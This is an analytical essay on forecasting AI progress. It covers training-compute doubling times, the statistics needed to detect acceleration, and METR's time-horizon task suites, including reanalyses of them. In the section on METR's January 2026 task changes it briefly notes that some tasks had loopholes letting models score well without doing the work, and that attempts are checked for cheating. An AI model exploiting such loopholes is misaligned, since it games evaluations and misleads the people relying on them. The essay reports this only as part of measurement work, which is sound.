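For notable models as a whole, the exponential has the best BIC, but another curve often has the best BIC when the sample changes. The hyperbola did very slightly better in cross-validation, which scores a curve on data held back from the fit. Epoch AI therefore found no alternative "robustly preferred", but it cannot rule out an acceleration. The best-fitting date for a change in growth rate is December 2018, with a 90% interval from November 2013 to October 2023, which covers most of the record. The growth rate after the change could be anywhere from 3.9-fold a year to more than 100,000-fold.

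Growth in the largest models' training compute clearly slowed, falling to about 4.2-fold a year at some point between late 2016 and mid-2019. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large, dedicated clusters of chips. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, had reached a similar result for models that used at least 10% of the previous record's compute. A line with a kink fit the data better than a straight one by 32 BIC points, where a difference of 5 to 10 already counts as strong evidence.

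So a change in doubling time can show up in data like these, but detecting this one took about 14 years of data. Epoch AI also fitted a line to only the 27 months after Sevilla and colleagues' paper. It estimated growth of 4.4-fold a year, close to the long-run rate, but the 90% interval ran from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. Those limits correspond to doubling times of 20 months, almost the pace before 2010, and 3.4 months, the pace OpenAI reported in 2018.

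### The latest figures

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is 4-fold to 6-fold a year, or a doubling time of 6.0 to 4.6 months. If OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of July 2025 would have used about 50,000 times as much compute as Grok 4, the xAI model that held the record.

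This series has little recent data. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run, although 14 months of growth at the trend rate should have produced one six or seven times larger. Perhaps nobody trained such a model, or perhaps someone did and outsiders have no good estimate of its compute.

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, but it used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to OpenAI's shift towards post-training, which refines a model after its initial training. These figures count only the final training run. With experiments included, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

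Some reasons to expect slower growth would not show up in a curve fitted to past compute. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. At this rate they will reach about nine months around 2027, and running them beyond that length stops making economic sense. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would drop from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 to 6.5 months. The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Developers can increase training compute faster than that for a while by using a larger share of the chips. The record for computing power in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according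 to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

### How much data a changing doubling time needs

Let t be time in years, and add a quadratic term to the straight line on a logarithmic axis:

log₂A = a + bt + ct²

The pace at time t is then b + 2ct doublings a year. A constant doubling time means c = 0, and a shrinking one means c > 0. Telling the two apart depends on how precisely c can be estimated from a given set of models.

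Suppose n models appear at even intervals over T years, and each lies off the curve by an independent random error with a standard deviation of s doublings. Measure time from the middle of the period, so that it runs from −T/2 to T/2. A straight line can imitate everything about the data except the way t² varies around its own average. That average is T²/12, and the variance around it is

T⁴/80 − T⁴/144 = T⁴/180

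The standard error of c is s divided by the square root of n times this variance:

standard error of c = s ÷ √(n · T⁴/180) ≈ 13.4 · s ÷ (√n · T²)

If the doubling time falls from 7 months to 4 in two years, the pace rises from 1.71 doublings a year to 3.00, or by 0.64 each year, and c is half of that, 0.32. With s at 0.5, a typical model lies about 40% above the curve or 30% below it. By the usual standard, c has to be about two standard errors from zero before we can say the doubling time changed.

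| Length of series | Models | Standard error of c | c ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 | 0.48 | 0.7 |
| 2 years | 110 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 3 years | 18 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 4 years | 24 | 0.086 | 3.8 |

With two years and 12 models, nothing is detectable. The doubling time has nearly halved, yet the test would notice only about one time in ten, and the 95% interval for c runs from roughly −0.6 to 1.3, which includes a sharp slowdown. If the same acceleration continues for four years, the test catches it about 95% of the time. (By then the doubling time is down to 2.8 months.)

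A longer series helps much more than extra models, because T is squared and n is under a square root. Reaching two standard errors within the first two years would take about 110 models. At six models a year, reaching that threshold takes a little over three years.

The average pace is much easier to estimate. The standard error of b is 3.46 · s ÷ (√n · T), which is 0.25 doublings a year for the two-year series. That gives an average doubling time of 5.1 months, with a 95% interval from about 4.2 to 6.5. So two years of data can show that AI is currently on a fast trend without showing whether the trend is speeding up, steady or slowing down. A forecaster who assumes a shrinking doubling time needs a reason beyond such a short series, such as an argument that AI is accelerating AI research.

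The formula also explains Epoch AI's inconclusive result for notable models. These range from small academic projects to the largest commercial models, and a typical one lies about 1.8 powers of ten, or six doublings, from the trend line. With s = 6, n = 333 and T = 14.4, the standard error of c is 0.021. Even if the doubling time had fallen steadily from about 8.3 months to 4.5 over the whole period, c would only just have reached two standard errors. This estimate is rough because the models are not evenly spaced in time. The ten largest models at each date scatter less than half as much, which is one reason their slowdown is easier to detect.

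### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes the models' errors are independent, which is optimistic for compute estimates. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, and recent models from secretive companies are among the hardest to estimate. An error shared by every model does little harm, but an error in only the latest models bends the line, as with METR's task lengths. In the four-year example, overestimating the compute of every final-year model by a factor of three would add 0.28 to c, almost as much as the real acceleration. Adding more models of the same kind would not help, since they would share the error.

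Two estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute differ by a factor of more than 200. OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth figure implies about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, while a later list from Epoch AI gives 6.5 × 10²⁰. Most of the compute in the original estimate went into simulating games to produce training data, so the lower figure probably leaves that out. With Epoch AI's figures, the doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is 5.8 months instead of 3.3. But the largest model of that time on Epoch AI's list is Google's 2016 translation system, GNMT, and measuring from AlexNet to GNMT gives 3.5 months. Early growth at the frontier was probably fast either way, but a doubling time calculated from only two models is unreliable.

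Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting trends to record-setting models, because outliers dominate them. One huge model can set a record so high that later models that would have continued the trend no longer count as records. When they fitted the seven record-setting models from 2016 to 2022, they found a doubling time of 8.5 months, with an interval from 2.3 to 19.3 months. Removing AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero increased the number of records to nine and reduced the doubling time to 7.5 months.

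Records can also speed up when the underlying trend doesn't. If models are scattered around the average in a bell curve, the largest of 10 is expected to lie 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of 40 to lie 2.2 above. Given the scatter among notable models, going from 10 releases a year to 40 would raise the yearly record by almost four doublings even if the average model stayed the same. Epoch AI reduces the influence of single outliers by using the ten largest models at each date, and its estimated growth rate hardly changes for any cutoff from 5 to 20. Estimates based on one company's flagships are less certain. For example, five GPT models give growth of 10.9-fold a year, with an interval from 4.0 to 62.6.

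The choice of field can also make a temporary growth rate look like a lasting trend. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017 to 2024, twice as fast as for notable models in general. Language models had started far below the largest systems in other fields, such as game-playing, and were catching up. Once they did, around 2020, growth among the largest language models slowed to about 5-fold a year.

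Finally, the formula applies to a test for smooth curvature chosen in advance. In practice, people often see a bend in a chart and then fit separate lines on either side. Random scatter nearly always produces an apparent bend somewhere, so a break date chosen for its fit will look more significant than it is. Sevilla and colleagues report doing something similar. They first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then set a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice. Under the other thresholds they tried, the large models' doubling time stayed between 10.3 and 11.6 months, but that check assumes that a separate group exists.

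Software can search for the best break date instead, as Epoch AI's did, but any test of the break must then account for that search. The textbook chi-squared test doesn't, so it isn't valid when the break date comes from the same data. In Epoch AI's data on all notable models, that test favours both a change of pace and a jump at about the 1% level, which would normally be good evidence, but neither the BIC nor the resamples supported that result. A fairer test is to fix the date and see whether models released afterwards stay on the new line. This is now possible for the apparent speed-up of METR's time horizons in 2024.

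## The faster doubling since 2024: a real change or a choice of window and tasks?

In March 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of about 7 months using six years of models, and 104 days using only models from 2024. Every model released since then helps to decide between these estimates. But METR changed its tasks twice in 2026, so a longer horizon on a newer chart can come from a better model, different tasks, or both.

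### What METR changed in January 2026

For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks to its 2025 suite, removed 15, and revised the definition or human completion time of another 53. This raised the total from 170 to 228 and left 102 of the original tasks unchanged. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software for running AI agents, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

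METR then measured 14 of its 33 models again. The table gives the doubling time of the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models | 2025 suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2019 could not change much, because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. It used their old horizons in both calculations, and those three models determine the early part of the line.

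The estimated pace of growth since 2023 rose by about a quarter without any new models, because METR's scores for older models went down and its scores for newer ones went up. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the November 2023 version from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. The new scores add about 0.8 doublings to the growth between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, and four-fifths of that comes from the lower score for GPT-4.

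The change of software explains little of this. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 did significantly better in Vivaria than in Inspect, but three models that METR ran on the new tasks had almost the same horizons in both programs. METR attributes the difference mainly to the tasks and to random noise, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The new figure of 131 days lies inside the old interval, but this is only weak evidence that the two estimates are consistent. The interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks. Because the two suites share many tasks, their results should agree more closely than the interval requires.

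### The start date matters more than the tasks

On both of METR's task suites, measuring the trend from a later start date gives a shorter doubling time. Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time roughly in half, while switching from the old suite to the new one cuts it by a fifth. Either the new tasks overstate the speed-up or the old ones understate it, but it appears with both.

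Estimates from short windows are still unreliable. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, compared with 210 days historically. METR's 104-day estimate implies that progress in 2024 was twice as fast as before, while Greenblatt's implies that it was only slightly faster and that the larger speedup came in 2025.

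On the new suite, the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 have horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, so there was almost no growth over those eight months. Starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out this flat stretch, which can make growth look faster. The flat stretch may be due to chance, since the interval for the later version runs from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes, and on the old tasks the same two models were more than half a doubling apart.

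### Running out of hard tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails to locate its 50% horizon. When a model passes most of the suite, a few very long tasks determine where the fitted curve crosses 50%. Adding long tasks in January helped for a while. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, explained why the interval was so wide in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. It passed enough medium-length tasks to rule out a short horizon, but failed too few long ones to rule out a very long horizon. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or thirteen months of progress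 at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It added the warning about values above 16 hours at the same time.

When so few tasks decide the result, the details of curve-fitting also matter more. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty on extreme parameter values that keeps the curve from fitting noise. Too strong a penalty can make the curve too flat, and for a model that passes most tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The January estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, and the correction probably explains why Lewis quotes 293. The difference is an eighth of a doubling, or about two weeks of progress, which is small compared with the confidence intervals.

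METR's list of models also has gaps. Each evaluation involves six attempts at every task, about a thousand in all, and people then check suspicious attempts for cheating, so METR needs at least a week or two per model. In May it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. A missing model can change the slope considerably over six months, though it hardly matters over six years.

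### The update of November 2026

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with a second suite, TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks estimated to take humans far longer, and more open-ended ones.

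Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, almost the same as the 109 days that the original suite gave for models since 2024. The match is partly luck, because the tasks and models differ. Still, the fast pace had continued after METR changed its tasks twice and added most of another year of models.

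The length of the time horizon is less certain than its doubling time, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and some of METR's earlier estimates were very inaccurate. If METR overestimates how long the longest tasks in particular take people, the week-long horizon is too long and the doubling time too short.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times could matter. If the times for every task were off in the same direction by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested for lack of data. If so, those tasks look too short, and real growth is faster than measured.

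METR has begun to judge some new models without relying on a horizon. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest in training a small language model quickly. The judgment helps in assessing the model's risks, but it isn't a number, so it can't be used in a regression to estimate the doubling time.

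### Predictions made in advance

The cleanest test of a growth rate is a prediction recorded before the results came in. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The record then was about five hours, set by Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by year's end. Cotra allowed for the possibility that the recent pace was faster than that trend and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. A poll of METR staff gave 29% for more than 32 hours.

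Seven weeks later Cotra withdrew the forecast as much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had already reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

With a few weeks of the year left, November's horizon of about 40 hours is near the 80th percentile of the January forecast. One result in five should land above the 80th percentile, so this isn't a bad miss. It is more telling that Cotra adjusted the long-run trend upwards only slightly, which turned out to be too little. The March guess now looks high, because getting from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the current pace, unless a model that METR hasn't yet measured is already well ahead.

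The same check works for the doubling times. Each row of the table starts from 5 hours in November 2025 and covers the next twelve months.

| Assumption | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days (trend since 2019) | 18 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days (since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1) | 34 hours |
| Doubling every 109 days (since 2024, 2025 suite) | 51 hours |
| First doubling 3.6 months, each later one 10% shorter | 72 hours |
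| Doubling every 89 days (since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1) | 86 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours |

The long-run trend falls short by more than a factor of two, and the fastest estimate overshoots by about as much. Those are the only misses large enough to mean much. The 40 hours come from a new suite, and the previous change of suite moved GPT-5 by 55%. Opus 4.5's starting level is uncertain by a factor of two as well. (GPT-6 Astra also came out before the update, so the real pace was a little faster than the table suggests.)

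The straight line through Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview does surprisingly well here, reaching 38 hours in November 2026. But if the line is extended backwards, it reaches zero at the end of September 2025, when GPT-5 had been out for weeks with a horizon of more than two hours on either suite. A steady gain in hours can therefore describe the past year only if the earlier years are left out.

### One faster exponential or a shrinking doubling time?

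So the pace since 2024 really is faster than one doubling every 7 months. This could mean either that growth switched once to a faster exponential, with a doubling time of around four months, or that the doubling time has been shrinking all along and will keep shrinking. Greenblatt's doubling times of 210, 185 and 135 days look like the start of such a decline.

If the doubling time is still shrinking, each step from one model to the next should be faster than the one before.

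| Period | Models | Horizon | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to February 2025 | GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.6 minutes to 1 hour | 3.8 |
| February to November 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 1 hour to about 5 | 3.9 |
| November 2025 to March 2026 | Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | about 5 hours to 16 | 2.4 |

The pace hardly changed for two years. The apparent sharp acceleration in the last step covers only four months and ends where METR's tasks stopped giving reliable results. If Mythos Preview's true horizon were 11 hours, the doubling time for that step would be 3.5 months, much like the others. If the 2.4-month doubling time had been real and had lasted, the horizon would have reached about 160 hours by November, four times what Faisal reports.

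The data therefore favour a single faster exponential, with a doubling time between three and four and a half months, but they do not rule out a gentle decline in the doubling time. After a year, a decline of 10% per doubling gives 72 hours, compared with about 50 for a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, and a change of task suite alone can produce a gap that size. The earlier calculation for training compute also showed that even a near-halving of the doubling time is hard to detect with about three years of models.

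The best argument for a shrinking doubling time is that long projects can be split into shorter tasks, but it can't be tested with the measurements so far. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, whereas a month-long software project splits fairly easily, and a project that takes years of labour should nearly always be split. Perhaps, then, few tasks are truly a year long, and most big projects are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks. In the extreme case, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning and assigning the work and others doing it. The horizon would then rise very quickly once it passed about 80 hours.

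Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on large projects benefit from a sense of the whole project that no task list captures, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough to do without that sense might itself take two months. "Consistently" also means a much higher success rate than 50%, so a 40-hour horizon is still well short of the level where the argument would start to apply.

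### Whether the boost is temporary

Growth could instead fall back to its old pace. The usual reason given is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Developers greatly expanded this training from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and some of that expansion can happen only once.

If reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of the computing power in a training run, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it accounts for half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute. If its faster growth before that point shortened the doubling time after 2024, the doubling time should lengthen again in 2026 or 2027.

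Evidence on the cause is mixed. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. This fits the argument that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. However, Greenblatt had thought it reasonable to expect a much bigger effect, with an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, and GPT-5 reached only 2.3 hours on the task suite used at the time. Reinforcement learning had grown a great deal by then, but progress was only somewhat faster than before.

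The doubling time was 3.6 months in November 2026, so it had not returned to 7 months. The boost from reinforcement learning may still be temporary, because something else may have replaced it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's investigation of Anthropic as showing that AI's contribution to research is now the main reason for the company's faster pace. One source of growth could be fading while another builds up, and the line on the chart would still be straight.

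The effect of a slowdown on a forecast depends on how many doublings remain. From 40 hours in November 2026, a working month of 167 hours is two doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would be reached in the summer of 2027, or in early 2028 if growth immediately returned to 7 months per doubling. A working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, which gives the summer of 2028 at the faster pace and early 2030 at the slower one. If the faster pace proved temporary, month-long tasks would therefore still fall within the 2027–2028 range, but year-long tasks could fall well outside it.

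### Tasks that need judgement

All these doubling times are for tasks that software can score. The November update also included tasks where success is a matter of judgement, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to assess. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's work on the same kind of task "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The two statements are in some tension, but at most, the best designs came close to being useful to METR.

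Models are evidently improving at this work too, but no one can say how fast, because there are few such tasks and their results are graded in words, which don't give a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A forecaster can predict month-long programming tasks in 2027 by extending METR's measured exponential, but predicting that AI will take over research by then also requires an assumption about how quickly its judgement will improve, which METR's trend doesn't provide.

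## Is human working time the right scale? Four reanalyses of METR's data

METR measures all of these doubling times on a scale of human working time. Its formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length lowers a model's odds of success by the same factor, whether the task goes from 1 minute to 2 or from 8 hours to 16. If that assumption fails, part of the trend's shape comes from the scale:

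doublings per year = ability gained per year ÷ difficulty added by each doubling

If each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty, steady gains in ability produce a constant doubling time. But where longer tasks are hardly any harder, the same gains double the time horizon several times in quick succession. The chart then bends upward even though the models are not improving any faster.

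METR's formula is a convenient description of the data and isn't based on a theory of problem-solving. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses a collection of mathematical problems to compare it with a formula in which success decays exponentially with human time itself. The two formulas give almost identical rankings of the models and similar horizons. *BRIDGE* (2026) also assumes that difficulty tracks human time. It uses METR's data to convert difficulty into human time for benchmarks that lack exact timings, so any error in the conversion also affects the estimates for those benchmarks.

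### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, from October 2026, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian estimate the link between human time and difficulty instead of assuming it. They use 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Each model has an ability α, each task has a difficulty θ, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α − βθ)))

where β is the same for all models. This is an item-response model, the type that examiners use to compare students and that Epoch AI uses for the ECI. A task's expected difficulty depends on its human time through a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The spline can be steep in one place and flat in another, but it can never go down. Single tasks and whole families of similar tasks can be harder or easier than the spline predicts.

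The fitted spline is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less extra ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Suppose ability rises by a steady 2 units a year. Each doubling of human time adds 1 unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only a quarter of a unit. (The quarter is invented for the example.)

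| Horizon | Doublings | Difficulty added | Time taken | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds to 2 minutes | 3.0 | 3.0 | 18 months | 6.0 |
| 2 to 30 minutes | 3.9 | 1.0 | 6 months | 1.5 |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 3.3 | 3.3 | 20 months | 6.0 |

Readers would conclude that growth was superexponential if they saw only the first two rows, or that AI progress was stalling if they saw only the last two.

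Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the spline was just fitting noise by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. The spline beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two curves are almost the same. METR had written in January that some kind of spline would be better than its own two-parameter curve, which it kept partly because it was easy to understand.

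### Whether the scale explains the speed-up in 2024

The best models crossed the flat stretch between early 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the end of 2024, when o1 reached 39 minutes. METR's doubling time seemed to fall from 7 months to between 3 and 4 months at close to the same time, so the two may be related.

However, the flat stretch hardly affects METR's published horizons, because METR fits one straight line through tasks of every length. After rescaling, those horizons match Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores with an R² of 0.996, more closely than they match the spline's horizons. METR's chart is in effect a chart of ability with its axis labeled in hours, and the 2024 speed-up appears in the ability scores too.

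An R² of 0.996 leaves little room for a change of pace, although a high R² doesn't always rule one out. For horizons spread evenly from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours, it means the fit typically misses by about a seventh of a doubling. By comparison, a year of growth at the 2024 rate adds 1.8 more doublings than a year at the long-run rate.

The fast pace also continued after the frontier left the flat stretch. The time horizon grew from 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to the 40 hours reported in November 2026, with all of that growth above 30 minutes. That is 5.3 doublings in 21 months, or one every four months.

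### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even where only a few people finished the task or METR estimated the time. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler repeated the analysis and included the uncertainty in these times.

Including the uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by only 14%. METR leaves out failed attempts. Counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%, or one to two months of progress at the current pace. Even a systematic error that shifted every horizon by a factor of 2.3 would equal only about four months of progress.

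The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. For a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 10% change is 11 days per doubling, or about two months in total as the time horizon grows from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people did the harder tasks, and that bias could change the slope more. Suppose the people who did the 8-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the 15-minute ones. The two lengths are five doublings apart on METR's scale, but the slower group would need 16 hours for the longer tasks, which makes the gap six doublings. If AI covered that range in 18 months, the measured doubling time would be 3.6 months and the corrected one 3.0 months.

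A different error, noise in the estimates of task length, exaggerates recent growth. METR found in March that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. With that much noise, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated, and the strongest models' horizons depend heavily on those tasks. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 7.6, while the horizons of models before Opus 4.5 changed little.

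That matters for anyone who thinks the latest models show the doubling time shrinking. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's figures for the two imply a doubling time of 1.9 months. If only Opus 4.6 needs the correction, the doubling time becomes 3.9 months and the sudden acceleration disappears. But the correction is very rough. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from none to a 150% increase.

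### Comparing models with people

People also fail long tasks. The success curve METR fitted to its hired professionals falls to 50% at 98 minutes and 22% at 16 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay from early 2026, argues that a model shouldn't need a 50% success rate on month-long tasks to count as human-level. It proposes a human-relative horizon, the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes but did better than METR's professionals on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours.

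The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The essay also compares an exponential with a hyperbola using the Akaike information criterion, a score similar to the BIC, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The hyperbola gets 0.99 and the exponential 0.01 for the human-relative horizon, compared with 0.45 and 0.55 for METR's 50% horizon. The hyperbola fitted to the human-relative horizon reaches infinity on 2 September 2026, when models would outperform METR's professionals at every task length.

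Much of this follows from the definition. If a model has a 50% horizon h and a slope β, and people have h₀ and β₀, the curves cross at a task length t* given by

ln t* = (β · ln h − β₀ · ln h₀) ÷ (β − β₀)

When β stays constant, ln t* rises β ÷ (β − β₀) times as fast as ln h. β is 0.84 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, and β₀ is 0.55 for the professionals, so the ratio is 2.9. A 6.8-month doubling time for h then becomes 2.3 months for t*, which accounts for most of the difference between 6.8 and 1.9 months without any acceleration.

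As β approaches β₀, the denominator approaches zero and t* grows without limit, even if the 50% horizon isn't growing any faster. That happened with Claude Opus 4.5, whose human-relative horizon the essay calculates as 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The table keeps the model's 50% horizon at 289 minutes and changes only the percentage by which its odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. For the professionals, the odds fall by 32% with each doubling.

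| Odds lost per doubling of task length | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|
| 44% (as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | 38 hours |
| 36% | 1,700 hours |
| 34% | 139,000 hours |
| 33% (fitted to Opus 4.5's results) | 7.4 billion hours |

The essay warns against taking the last figure literally but suggests that it supports a hyperbola. A hyperbola would require the models' slopes to approach the human slope steadily. The essay's trend line fits those slopes poorly, with an R² of about 0.3, and if extended it reaches the human slope around 2029, not 2026. METR's March analysis found that one slope shared by all models predicted unseen results better than a separate slope for each. With a shared slope steeper than the human one, the human-relative horizon never becomes infinite, and it grows exponentially whenever the 50% horizon does.

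The weight of 0.99 is also uncertain because it comes from a small set of models that excludes GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the essay acknowledges that the result is sensitive to which models are included. The human success rates are just as uncertain, since METR's pay scheme encouraged people to abandon long tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon falls from 840,000 years to 36 minutes, slightly below the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39 minutes.

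The essay is more convincing about thresholds. A forecast that AI will match human programmers once it has a 50% horizon of a month assumes that people succeed at least half the time on tasks of that length and difficulty. METR has no data on whether they do. If people succeed less often, AI could match them earlier than the forecast implies, even if the growth law stays the same.

### Slope, level and curvature

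The average slope is the most robust part of METR's trend. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) used another item-response model, which fits all tasks and AI models together, and estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The human-relative horizon has a much shorter doubling time, but it measures a different quantity, so the two estimates don't conflict.

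The level is much less certain, especially at high success rates. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Moss gets 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random, because some short tasks are very hard for AI. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model had produced 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent AI models. That statistical model handled tasks with estimated human times separately, whereas Moss's counted errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty.

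None of the reanalyses establishes the curvature. Moss fitted four curves to ability over time: a straight line (which means exponential growth in hours), a quadratic, a power law and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, including when Moss added METR's older models. Their forecasts were far apart:

| Growth in ability | Average date for a one-month horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
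| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Levelling off | almost never | – |

These dates are based on a month of about 720 hours, including nights and weekends, so they are later than they would be for a 167-hour working month. The forecasts also predate the 2026 models. But they show that a forecaster can move the milestone from 2028 to 2027 by choosing a different curve, even when no data favour that curve.

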